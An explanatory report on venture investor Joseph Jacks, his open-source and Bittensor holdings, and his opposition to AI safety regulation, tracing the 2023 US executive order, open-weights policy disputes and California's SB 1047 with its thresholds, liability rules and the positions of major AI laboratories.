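# Joseph Jacks's opposition to AI safety regulation, including California's SB 1047

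## Who Joseph Jacks is and what he has at stake

Joseph Jacks is a venture capitalist in San Francisco who invests in companies built on open-source software. He founded his firm, OSS Capital, in 2018. He publicly opposes heavy regulation of artificial intelligence, and in 2024 he signed an open letter urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, a state bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.

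The wider dispute is over what developers of powerful AI models owe the public before any harm occurs. Advocates of safety regulation want developers to test their models, report on them or, in the strictest proposals, get a government licence first. Opponents come from several camps, and Jacks belongs to the one that builds and funds open-source software. People in that camp worry that rules written with a few rich laboratories in mind will also apply to anyone who publishes a model for others to use. Jacks is a minor figure in the dispute, but his financial interests align so plainly with his opinions that it makes sense to describe them first.

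### From Kubernetes to a venture fund

Jacks came to investing through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Google released it in 2014 as open source, which means anyone may read, use, change and share the code under a licence that does not discriminate between users or uses. Even a direct competitor of Google may sell services around Kubernetes without asking Google.

Jacks co-founded Kismatic, one of the first businesses built on Kubernetes, and the software firm Apprenda bought it in 2016, according to TechCrunch's *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups*. He also started KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference, though by his own account he organised the first two events with others. Kismatic gave the conference to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, a summary of Jacks's essays and interviews,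 recounts that while Kubernetes was still young, Jacks argued that an independent community should govern it instead of Google. So he objected to one large company controlling a shared technology before he became interested in AI.

His next start-up, Aljabr, did not succeed. Around the same time he began blogging about companies built on open source, and the blog led him to start a fund, although he had no investing experience. The first fund, of $52 million, took nearly three years to raise, and Jacks says almost all of the money came during the 2021 bull market. By the time TechCrunch interviewed him, OSS Capital had raised three funds of around $50 million each and made about 80 investments. Most of its backers are individuals, including the WordPress co-creator Matt Mullenweg and the Shopify founder Tobias Lütke.

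The firm funds what Jacks calls commercial open-source companies. He told Ben Rometsch in *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source* (2021) that such a company would not exist without a particular open-source technology alongside it. A company that merely uses open-source tools, as nearly every software firm does, does not qualify. Many of these companies earn their money through "open core", in which they give away the central product and charge for hosting or for extra features that large customers want. The companies OSS Capital has backed include Cal.com, an open-source alternative to the scheduling service Calendly.

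Jacks's venture fund, OSS Capital, backs companies that give their product away. He argues that such a company can become enormous while keeping only a small share of the value it creates, provided that enough people adopt the free part. That part therefore has to stay free. OSS Capital seeks a right of consent over any change to a portfolio company's core licence, because users who built on open code tend to feel betrayed when the licence becomes more restrictive.

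There is some evidence that the model pays. The Linux Foundation (2025) reported that commercial open-source start-ups raised $26.4 billion in 2024, and that their valuations averaged seven times those of closed-source peers when they went public and fourteen times when they were acquired. The foundation produced these figures with a venture fund and a trade alliance for such start-ups, and the valuation comparison excludes companies that neither went public nor were acquired.

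Jacks is candid about his financial motives. He told TechCrunch that "OSS Capital does not invest in open source" but multiplies its clients' money, and that he was "very interested in making tons of money" himself. He told Rometsch that he was "not an ideological person", that there was nothing wrong with closed-source companies, and that they would be around for another hundred years. His opposition to AI regulation therefore does not seem to rest on a belief that those companies are illegitimate.

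### Why open models matter to these companies

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A model has open weights when anyone can download these numbers, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. Meta called its open-weights model Llama 3.1 "open source", and the hosts of the Changelog podcast put that term in quotation marks when they discussed the model with Jacks in *Open is the way* (2024). By Buteau's account, Jacks argued there that weights and source code are different artefacts and that the older vocabulary fits releases like Llama badly. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, partly agrees with him, writing in *A candid conversation on The Changelog Podcast about defining Open Source AI*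 that open-source AI "is not the same as Open Source software".

People still use the term "open source" loosely. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a primer that uses SB 1047 as its case study, describes the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as one of the strongest open-source models in the world at the time. Strictly speaking, it was an open-weights model. The difference often matters less to a start-up than being able to get the weights at all.

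A company that has the model's weights can fine-tune it, meaning train it further, usually at a small fraction of the original computing cost. For example, a start-up that sells software for checking contracts could download Llama, whose expensive initial training Meta paid for, and train it on several thousand contracts that lawyers have already marked up. The resulting model would be better than the original at spotting a missing clause.

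The alternative is to rent a closed model from its developer over the internet. This works for plenty of companies, but it fits poorly with an open-core business, which in part sells customers the ability to inspect the product and run it on their own machines. If the product sends every hard question to another company's servers, customers can't inspect or run the model that answers it, and the supplier can change the price. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue more generally, in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, that open tools are cheap to get and leave developers wide latitude to modify them, so start-ups and researchers will probably build on them. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm, so theirs is also an investor's view.

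An archived copy of OSS Capital's homepage from October 2024, *OSSC for an open future*, lists 26 companies in its portfolio. At least four of them make AI models or pay other people to make them: Stability AI, Liquid AI, Nous Research and Bittensor. Most of the others sell ordinary software, such as project trackers, remote-desktop tools and document signing. A law on very large AI models would affect those companies only indirectly, by changing which models they could download and on what terms. AI companies are a minority of the portfolio by number, but Bittensor makes the firm's exposure to such a law look much larger.

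### Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays people for AI work in a cryptocurrency called TAO. It has been running since 2021, and anyone can join without approval. The work happens in "subnets", each of which is a separate market for one kind of service, such as collecting data or running models for users. Contributors called miners supply the service. Other participants, called validators, score the results, and the network issues new TAO according to the scores. One subnet, Chutes, rents out computing power for running AI models. Khatri (2025) reported in *Why Bittensor (TAO) is drawing in crypto investors* that Chutes processed nearly two trillion pieces of text within a few months of its launch.

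The supply of TAO is capped at 21 million coins, the same as Bitcoin's. In December 2025 the network cut its daily issue from 7,200 coins to 3,600, according to Fortune (2025). Jacks told Khatri in May 2025 that the largest holder had about 500,000 TAO worth some $175 million, or roughly $350 a coin. At that price, the 7,200 coins then issued each day were worth about $2.5 million. The coins keep that value only as long as buyers expect the network to be useful. Tekin Salimi, whose fund dao5 was an early backer, told Khatri that the biggest risk was subnets failing to find real customers, since some of them must eventually turn a profit and survive without the subsidy.

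In January 2024, OSS Capital committed $25 million to the Bittensor ecosystem, a sum about half the size of one of the firm's funds. Buteau, summarising Jacks's announcement, says the money was for grants, start-ups, validators, subnets and long-term holdings over more than ten years. TechCrunch later gave a figure of $40 million across Bittensor and two other crypto-related projects, which is compatible with the $25 million. Neither account shows how much OSS Capital had spent or how much went into coins. Khatri gives dollar estimates for three other early backers' holdings but not for OSS Capital's.

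Bittensor also fits the firm's own definition only loosely. It is not a company, and Jacks points out that it "has raised zero dollars from venture capital". Investors buy its coin or back firms that work on the network. Jacks told TechCrunch that he was not "diversifying into crypto", but at the time he was changing the firm's regulatory status because of its crypto investments.

Jacks's ties to Bittensor go beyond the $25 million. He runs a second company, Latent Holdings, which builds tools for the network, including a tracker of TAO statistics. OSS Capital's homepage showed four people, including Sami Kassab, whose title was "Partner: Bittensor." He has since left to run a fund devoted to Bittensor. According to the investor database F4 Fund, which is not the strongest source, OSS Capital led a $10.5 million investment in July 2025 in Manifold Labs, which builds infrastructure for Bittensor.

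In August 2025, Jacks and the author and investor James Altucher launched The TAO Pod, a podcast about the network. The notes to the first episode, Altucher's *Will Bittensor be Bigger than Bitcoin?* (2025), list among its topics the danger of a few companies controlling AI, the claim that Bittensor could reach superintelligence sooner than Elon Musk's xAI, and the possibility that TAO might become five to ten times as valuable as Bitcoin. The notes don't attribute those predictions to either host, but they quote Jacks calling Bittensor "the most expressive language of value" in history. Altucher also has money in Bittensor, and wrote in *The Next OpenAI is Tokenized* that he buys TAO every month.

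A later episode came closer to the subject of regulation. Altucher introduced it in *If This AI Fails, So Does Humanity* by complaining that about five companies and perhaps three governments were deciding what AI learns and who gets to use it, and he praised "permissionless" AI as the remedy. These are Altucher's words, not Jacks's, but they help explain why an investor in Bittensor might take a licensing rule personally, since a licence needs an applicant and a network that anyone can join has no obvious one.

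### What the interest does to the argument

Jacks stands to gain financially if open AI thrives. His funds own stakes in companies that make or use open models, and his firm has committed millions to a coin whose price depends on demand for decentralised AI. A general partner ordinarily takes a share of a fund's profits.

Jacks's financial interest matters where listeners have to take his word for something, above all with forecasts. It doesn't refute his arguments. If he claims that a licensing rule would shut out small developers, for example, readers can check that against the text of the rule. But his interest is awkward for the argument about regulatory capture, meaning rules that the regulated firms have shaped to serve themselves instead of the public, because that argument is about who benefits. Anyone who distrusts a large laboratory's call for regulation because the laboratory would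 profit should be equally wary of an investor in open-source AI who calls for less regulation.

Jacks was defending community control of Kubernetes, and then raising money for open-source companies, years before the Bittensor commitment, so his belief in openness probably led to the holdings rather than the reverse. But a belief in open source doesn't settle what someone thinks about AI law, and he signed the veto letter about eight months after the $25 million commitment. As a holder of TAO, he might also gain from strict rules on the big closed laboratories, since they could push customers towards a network that regulators would struggle to reach. He does not appear to have argued for such rules.

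### What he has said about regulation

Jacks has discussed effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in an interview, but no statement has turned up in which he adopts the label. E/acc is the view that technological progress, and AI above all, should go faster and with few restraints. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware start-up Extropic, signed the same veto letter as Jacks. The topics of Verdon's interview in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) include why open-source AI needs no regulation and whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI".

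Jacks's confirmed public record on AI regulation consists of a podcast interview with Tom Edwards of Complete Tech Heads, *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES*, whose title quotes him, and his signature on the veto letter, *Open Letter* (2024), where he is number 206 of 228. According to the episode notes for the crypto podcast Unchained, he and Kassab also discussed the dangers AI poses to humanity and whether Bittensor could reduce them, but that topic concerns safety more than law. His known essays deal with investing, Kubernetes, open-source business and Bittensor. No post on X about AI regulation could be confidently traced to him, but this is weak evidence of silence because he has an active account there and search engines cover X poorly. The interview is audio with a list of topics but no published transcript, and the letter's text belongs equally to everyone who signed,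 so the interview's title is the only sentence about AI regulation in Jacks's own words that is readily available in writing.

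## Licensing proposals and the 2023 executive order

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the most powerful AI models, including OpenAI's. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, which he did not specify. Registration is milder than licensing because a developer has to inform the government but doesn't need its permission. Altman also wanted companies to test models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results, and he hoped that other countries would license AI too.

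Such a system would have suited OpenAI. Altman said the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, with help from outside safety experts. It sold access to its strongest models over the internet and shared their weights only with Microsoft, its partner and investor, in part to protect its intellectual property. A licence requiring testing and tight control would have required little that OpenAI wasn't already doing. That is some evidence of self-interest, but a company that sincerely believed in those precautions would also adopt them and recommend them to others.

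### Jacks's interview

According to the timed list of topics for his interview with Edwards, Jacks spent about seven minutes on "OpenAI and regulatory capture", then nearly six on "e/acc vs Doomerism". "Doomerism" is a mocking name for the belief that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The two men then talked for three minutes about whether humanity could lose control of AI.

Without a transcript, readers can't tell what Jacks argued, only which topics he discussed. His answer on loss of control would be especially useful, because someone who thinks it can't happen opposes safety rules for a different reason than someone who thinks it can and expects licences to make it more likely.

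The interview is undated, but it is episode 14, and the podcast's episode 15 covers the May 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI. Jacks therefore probably spoke before then, and before SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, though episode numbers are weak evidence. It is unclear whether he had in mind Altman's proposal, President Biden's executive order, or regulation in general. In the title he complains only of "over-regulation", which leaves room for some regulation. Nobody can check his forecast of "CENTURIES".

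### How a licence could protect large laboratories

Other investors and open-source advocates have made the capture argument in writing. It begins with compliance costs, many of which are about the same for small and large developers. If a licence cost $2 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a laboratory that spends $200 million on training a model would pay an extra 1%, while a start-up that spends $4 million would pay an extra 50%. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warned a Senate forum in December 2023 that calls for licensing would lead to rules that the dominant companies would exploit and that would push start-ups aside (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). His firm argued in a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed that heavy rules would also fall on the researchers and hobbyists who contribute to open-source projects.

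The obvious objection is that Altman proposed licences only for models above some level of capability, which a start-up with a $4 million model would probably never reach. The op-ed replied that the rules would start to apply "at the point when an open model becomes a competitive threat". This is a stronger argument than the one about paperwork, because a start-up that builds its product on Llama could be exempt from every rule and still suffer if Meta failed to get a licence for the next version.

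If a licence required its holder to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model, no developer, however rich, could publish weights under it. OpenAI can watch how customers use a model on its own servers and can switch the model off, but a developer that publishes weights can do neither. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned that once an open model is out, "you have no real recourse to pull it back". a16z quoted the remark as an example of large companies turning officials against open source, but Hassabis was right that a released model can't be recalled. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in which companies defended open models, conceded that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

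Some supporters of strict rules accept this openly. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, said that if no open model above a certain level could pass a safety test, there should be no open models above that level. He called this "the whole point". The capture argument has little force against Mowshowitz, who has no laboratory to protect. Opponents would have to show that the danger is smaller than he believes, or that a ban wouldn't reduce it.

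Critics also questioned who would write the rules. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to advise it on AI safety, and a16z pointed out that none of its 22 members represented a start-up. In Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, compared AI regulation to an imagined 1970s in which the government feared large databases and let only IBM build them freely, after IBM had helped draft the regulations. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, worried in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such rules could concentrate power, and preferred to regulate high-risk uses of AI.

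Mowshowitz objected that regulating uses would be more intrusive than regulating large training runs. Those runs happen in a few places, but anyone with a downloaded model can use it in forbidden ways in private, so enforcement would mean checking what ordinary people ask their computers to do.

None of these steps can be credited to Jacks. His interview confirms only that he discussed regulatory capture in connection with OpenAI.

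### Does the evidence support the capture argument?

In his statement, Casado argued that open source is safer because many people can search the code for flaws. To the objection that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can explain, he replied that recent advances had "solved this problem". The claim was false, as Casado later admitted. This serious error weakens his case that open scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary", since model weights are not readable code, but it doesn't affect his point about compliance costs.

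*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the best direct study of regulatory capture in AI, suggests that capture often weakens or prevents regulation rather than adding to it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers take up, and 13 described direct advocacy.

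Seventeen interviews can't show how often capture happens, and the experts may share a bias towards regulation. Still, a company can capture a regulator by blocking a rule as well as by writing one, and venture investors who lobby against licensing could be capturing regulators too.

Altman's later conduct complicates the simplest version of the argument. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. If licensing reliably kept out competitors, OpenAI had little reason to abandon the idea just as its competitors were multiplying. A cynic could answer that OpenAI changed its position because the new administration disliked regulation. The reversal could reflect a change of mind or a change of tactics, so it reveals little about Altman's motives in 2023.

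By then, senior US officials were making the capture argument. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

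### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, about five months after Altman's testimony. Most of its roughly 20,000 words were instructions to federal agencies to study AI or write guidance on it. The short part that bound developers required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the weights and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. As Mowshowitz noted, the order created no licence and no new legal liability. A developer who had filed the reports could release the model without waiting for an answer.

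*What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, who study AI policy and favour openness, called the order good news on paper and pointed out that no open model was near the main threshold at the time. Meta later said it used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. That model was then among the strongest with open weights, and it used less than two-fifths of the computing that would have triggered a report.

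Many investors reacted as if Biden had adopted Altman's plan. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Sinofsky called the whole order a clear case of regulatory capture.

Their alarm had some basis. The order defined the models of concern as those with at least "tens of billions of parameters" that could be easily modified to perform well at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological weapons. Several open models were already that large. The Commerce Department could replace the provisional figure of 10^26. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, feared that later stages of implementation would go badly. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed threshold every year.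 Mowshowitz, who thought most of the reaction "unhinged", agreed that small rules often grow into large ones and that this was the right reason to worry. One of his readers added that the order mattered most for introducing terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into government, where later rules could reuse them. A few months later, California's legislators reused the 10^26 figure in SB 1047.

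Biden had also ordered a study of open weights, which mattered more directly to investors like Jacks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments early in 2024. Its request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, described several feared harms. Fine-tuning was getting cheaper, so more people could adapt a downloaded model to do damage, with nobody monitoring them. Attackers might also practise on an open model before attacking a closed one trained on similar data.

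The agency reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and it recommended that the government watch for signs of danger. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*, qualified this with "for now at least". The one part of the order aimed directly at open models had ended in their favour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

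### No record of Jacks opposing the order

On November 3, 2023, a group of investors, academics and start-up founders wrote to Biden about the order. According to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, they warned that it could stifle innovation and offered to help develop rules that left room for open source. The signatories included Marc Andreessen, Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, but no source found so far lists Jacks among them. The letter repeated the false claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem, and the programmer John Carmack, who signed it, later said that he hadn't proofread it.

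Jacks also had the chance to sign Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared the day after the order. Its signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that the wrong kind of regulation concentrates power. This position was milder than the letter to Biden, and people who disagreed about how freely developers should release models signed it. Mozilla's page displays 82 of the 1,821 names. Jacks's name is not among them, and whether it is among the other 1,739 is unknown.

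No post or article by Jacks about the 2023 executive order has turned up. The Changelog podcast released its interview with him on July 31, 2024, the day after the government published its findings on open weights, but the episode's description mentions no AI law. Any opposition by Jacks to the order is therefore undocumented. It would fit his statements about over-regulation, but he may also have been indifferent, since the order's reporting rule applied to none of the open models his companies could download.

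### Open models under pressure in 2026

Federal interest in controlling AI returned under Trump. By May 2026, fifteen months after Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", Platformer was describing the administration's "AI doomer moment". An executive order of June 2 provided for voluntary government review of AI models, which stopped short of the licensing that Altman had once proposed.

That July, an opinion piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *6 months to live for open models* reported that White House officials were discussing another executive order, this one on open models. Its author stressed that nothing was official and expected any order to cover only government use of models of Chinese origin. The fear was that wider restrictions would follow. The piece also accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of leading a capture campaign against Chinese developers over distillation,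 which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defended distillation as a normal technique, arguing that a targeted law should deal with any unlawful extraction of value from closed models. They also argued that openness helps security, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and a country that relies on a few closed models has a few single points of failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarised both sides of the dispute, saying that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, but that nobody can then stop criminals from using it.

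By August, more than 200 organisations had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic had not. The dispute is therefore hard to describe as closed laboratories against everyone else, though a16z had argued two years earlier that large companies can praise openness in public because regulation will stop open models before they become dangerous rivals. Anthropic's absence is weak evidence of its intentions, and the accusation against it came from an opponent.

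Safety licensing reappeared that August in a federal bill. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that the bill's full licensing scheme would cover only developers with very large revenues and very large spending on AI. An early analysis he cited concluded that the bill wouldn't end open source, but that the regulator could move the thresholds. The 2023 order had raised much the same worry.

The most immediate pressure on open models in 2026 thus seems to have come from rivalry with China, which at least one closed laboratory was accused of encouraging. Safety licensing was a more distant prospect. This matters for the capture argument because a rule aimed only at Chinese models would protect American laboratories from competition without imposing compliance costs on American start-ups. But commercial and security motives overlap. A closed laboratory's complaint about distillation is commercial,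 and it also becomes a security matter when the company doing the distilling is Chinese.

OSS Capital is not listed on either version of the July letter. Two AI companies in its portfolio, Liquid AI and Nous Research, signed the longer version, as did Automattic, which is run by OSS Capital backer Matt Mullenweg. No statement by Jacks on the letter, the June order or the proposed limits on Chinese models has been found.

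## California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is the only AI bill on which Jacks took a documented position. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Wiener rewrote large parts of the bill after introducing it, so some well-known criticisms concern clauses that were no longer in it when Jacks signed the letter urging a veto.

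### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its main duties on developers of "covered models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

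Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

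Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

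Under SB 1047, developers judged the risk themselves rather than applying for a license, and had up to 30 days after release to submit their first compliance statement. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

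Wiener made several changes with open developers in mind. The version the state Senate passed in May also covered any model that performed as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that this clause would have covered more and more models as training became more efficient. Wiener replaced it with the $100 million test. The final bill also limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer", so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer. A California State Assembly document assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch.

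The bill's standard of care also changed. In July it would still have required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk. By August it would have required the developer to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law.

### The letter Jacks signed

Jacks is listed on the veto letter as "Joseph Jacks, Founder, OSS Capital", number 206 of 228 signatories. Many signatories added a message to the governor, but the list shows none from Jacks. The list is dated September 16, 2023, evidently a mistake for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023. People signed through a web form, and at least four names appear twice, so the organisers don't seem to have checked entries closely, though nothing suggests that Jacks's entry is false.

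The short *Open Letter* that Jacks endorsed says that SB 1047 "would stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses. It also says that the signatories favour "thoughtful regulation" that is based on evidence and makes AI safer. It doesn't explain how the bill would stifle open source and doesn't mention regulatory capture.

Some signatories did allege regulatory capture in their own messages. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research, a company in OSS Capital's portfolio, called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Jordan Coursey and Leon Gerard Vandenberg made the same charge. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Jacks therefore had a financial connection to a company that said it was moving because of the bill, but Mitra's and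 Quesnelle's statements are their own. No post by Jacks about SB 1047 has turned up.

Jacks was not a leader of the campaign against SB 1047. After the veto, Andrew Ng thanked the bill's main opponents in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He named Martin Casado, for organising the community, along with Yann LeCun, Marc Andreessen and several others, but not Jacks. He added that there were far too many more to list.

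### Liability for released weights

Other opponents supplied an argument for the letter's claim about open source. If Meta trained a covered model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and published the weights, someone could download the model, fine-tune the refusals away and use it to attack a power grid. Meta couldn't stop this, yet the bill's duty of care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that Meta did not control. Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private, and that cautious corporate lawyers would recommend doing so.

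As with licensing, the bill's rules could hurt start-ups even if they did not apply to them. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia scientist who signed the veto letter, wrote that open-source developers rely on models that large organisations train, and that the bill would make publishing those models too risky. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, warned that start-ups would lose access to advanced models and come to depend on proprietary ones. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, another company in OSS Capital's portfolio, made a similar argument in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024).

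In April, Jeremy Howard criticised an early version of the bill, which lacked most of the later concessions, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). Mozilla (2024), which had submitted comments with the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, still saw a risk of "serious harms" to open source after the final vote. Ng called the bill an attack on open source in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He thought lawmakers should regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology, and he said at a public event that he would struggle to know what the bill required of him.

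The change to "reasonable care" weakened this objection but did not eliminate it. A court judging whether a developer had been careful enough could compare its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Closed laboratories can monitor their users and cut them off, so a company that published weights might look careless by comparison. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the veto letter, had a broader worry that developers would copy one another's precautions because that was the safest course in court.

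The bill would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or passed it to users. Open-source licences normally disclaim all liability, which helps make it safe to give software away. A developer of a covered model could not have relied on such a disclaimer against a claim under SB 1047.

Wiener's side had good answers to some of these objections. At the same event as Ng, Wiener said he supported open source and that his goal was "not to shut down open source". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening people who built on open models. He pointed to the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, above which responsibility moved to the company doing the fine-tuning. His office described the bill in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as a "light touch"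 that wrote the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. A developer also had a defence if its model had not materially contributed to the harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz gave a blunter answer, quoted in Understanding AI, that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". That is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but less so for a general tool that has a small chance of contributing to an expensive cyberattack and may prevent many others. Understanding AI compared such models to trucks, which can carry bombs but which nobody proposes to ban. It noted that it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count the benefits of a release in its defence.

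The dispute is harder to settle because of an oddity in the bill's final text, which counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning stayed within 3×10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tunes, which critics feared most. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treated every fine-tune below the compute threshold as a derivative, which is probably what the legislature meant. Meta's lawyers could hardly have relied on the literal reading anyway, because the safety protocol had to cover the risk that somebody would modify the model.

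### The thresholds applied to Llama

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama 3.1's training used 38% of the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so at that rate Llama 3.1 would have cost around $38 million. SB 1047 would not have applied to it because it was below both the compute and cost thresholds.

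Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on 10 billion tokens, a lot of text for a small company. That takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations and costs about $24,000 at the same price. The fine-tuning threshold is more than a thousand times higher. To reach it, the start-up would have to train the model on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four-fifths of what Meta used to train it originally. Even then, the start-up would not have become a covered developer by that route, because the fine-tuning threshold applied only to models built from covered ones.

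Most of OSS Capital's companies were therefore far from having duties under the bill. The critics were worried about Llama 4. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on nearly two trillion tokens, so Meta had increased its training compute almost fifty-fold in one generation. Another 2.6-fold increase would have crossed 10^26. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also presumed that it would cover a large Llama 4.

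Under the $100 million test, however, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied if the price of computing halved. Understanding AI said laboratories might become efficient enough never to spend $100 million on a training run, which would have made the law ineffective. It considered it more likely that the best models would cost more than $100 million, but not so much that Meta would stop giving them away for financial reasons. SB 1047 could then have split the market into strong closed models and much weaker open ones. This is a reasonable worry, though it depends on a guess about how Meta's lawyers would have interpreted "reasonable care".

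### Did large laboratories want the bill?

If SB 1047 was an attempt at capture by the biggest companies, most of them hid their enthusiasm well.

| Company | Its models in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| Google | Mainly closed, with some smaller open ones | Opposed it |
| Meta | Open weights | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Closed | Judged it good on balance, after asking for amendments |
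| xAI | Mainly closed, with one older model published | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it |

OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because its chief executive had asked Congress for licensing a year earlier. The company argued that risks such as biological weapons were a national security matter for the federal government. TechCrunch summarised Wiener's reaction in its headline, *OpenAI’s opposition to California’s AI law makes no sense, says state senator* (2024). When he introduced the bill, Wiener had said that California needed to act because Congress was paralysed.

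Anthropic is a better candidate because it sells closed models, asked for changes and got several of them, and then cautiously supported the bill. But those changes weakened the bill, and a company trying to burden its competitors would more naturally have asked for stricter rules. Jan Alberts, another signatory of the veto letter, accused supporters of setting up companies to profit from the law, which would also be self-interest, but of a different kind from a large laboratory's.

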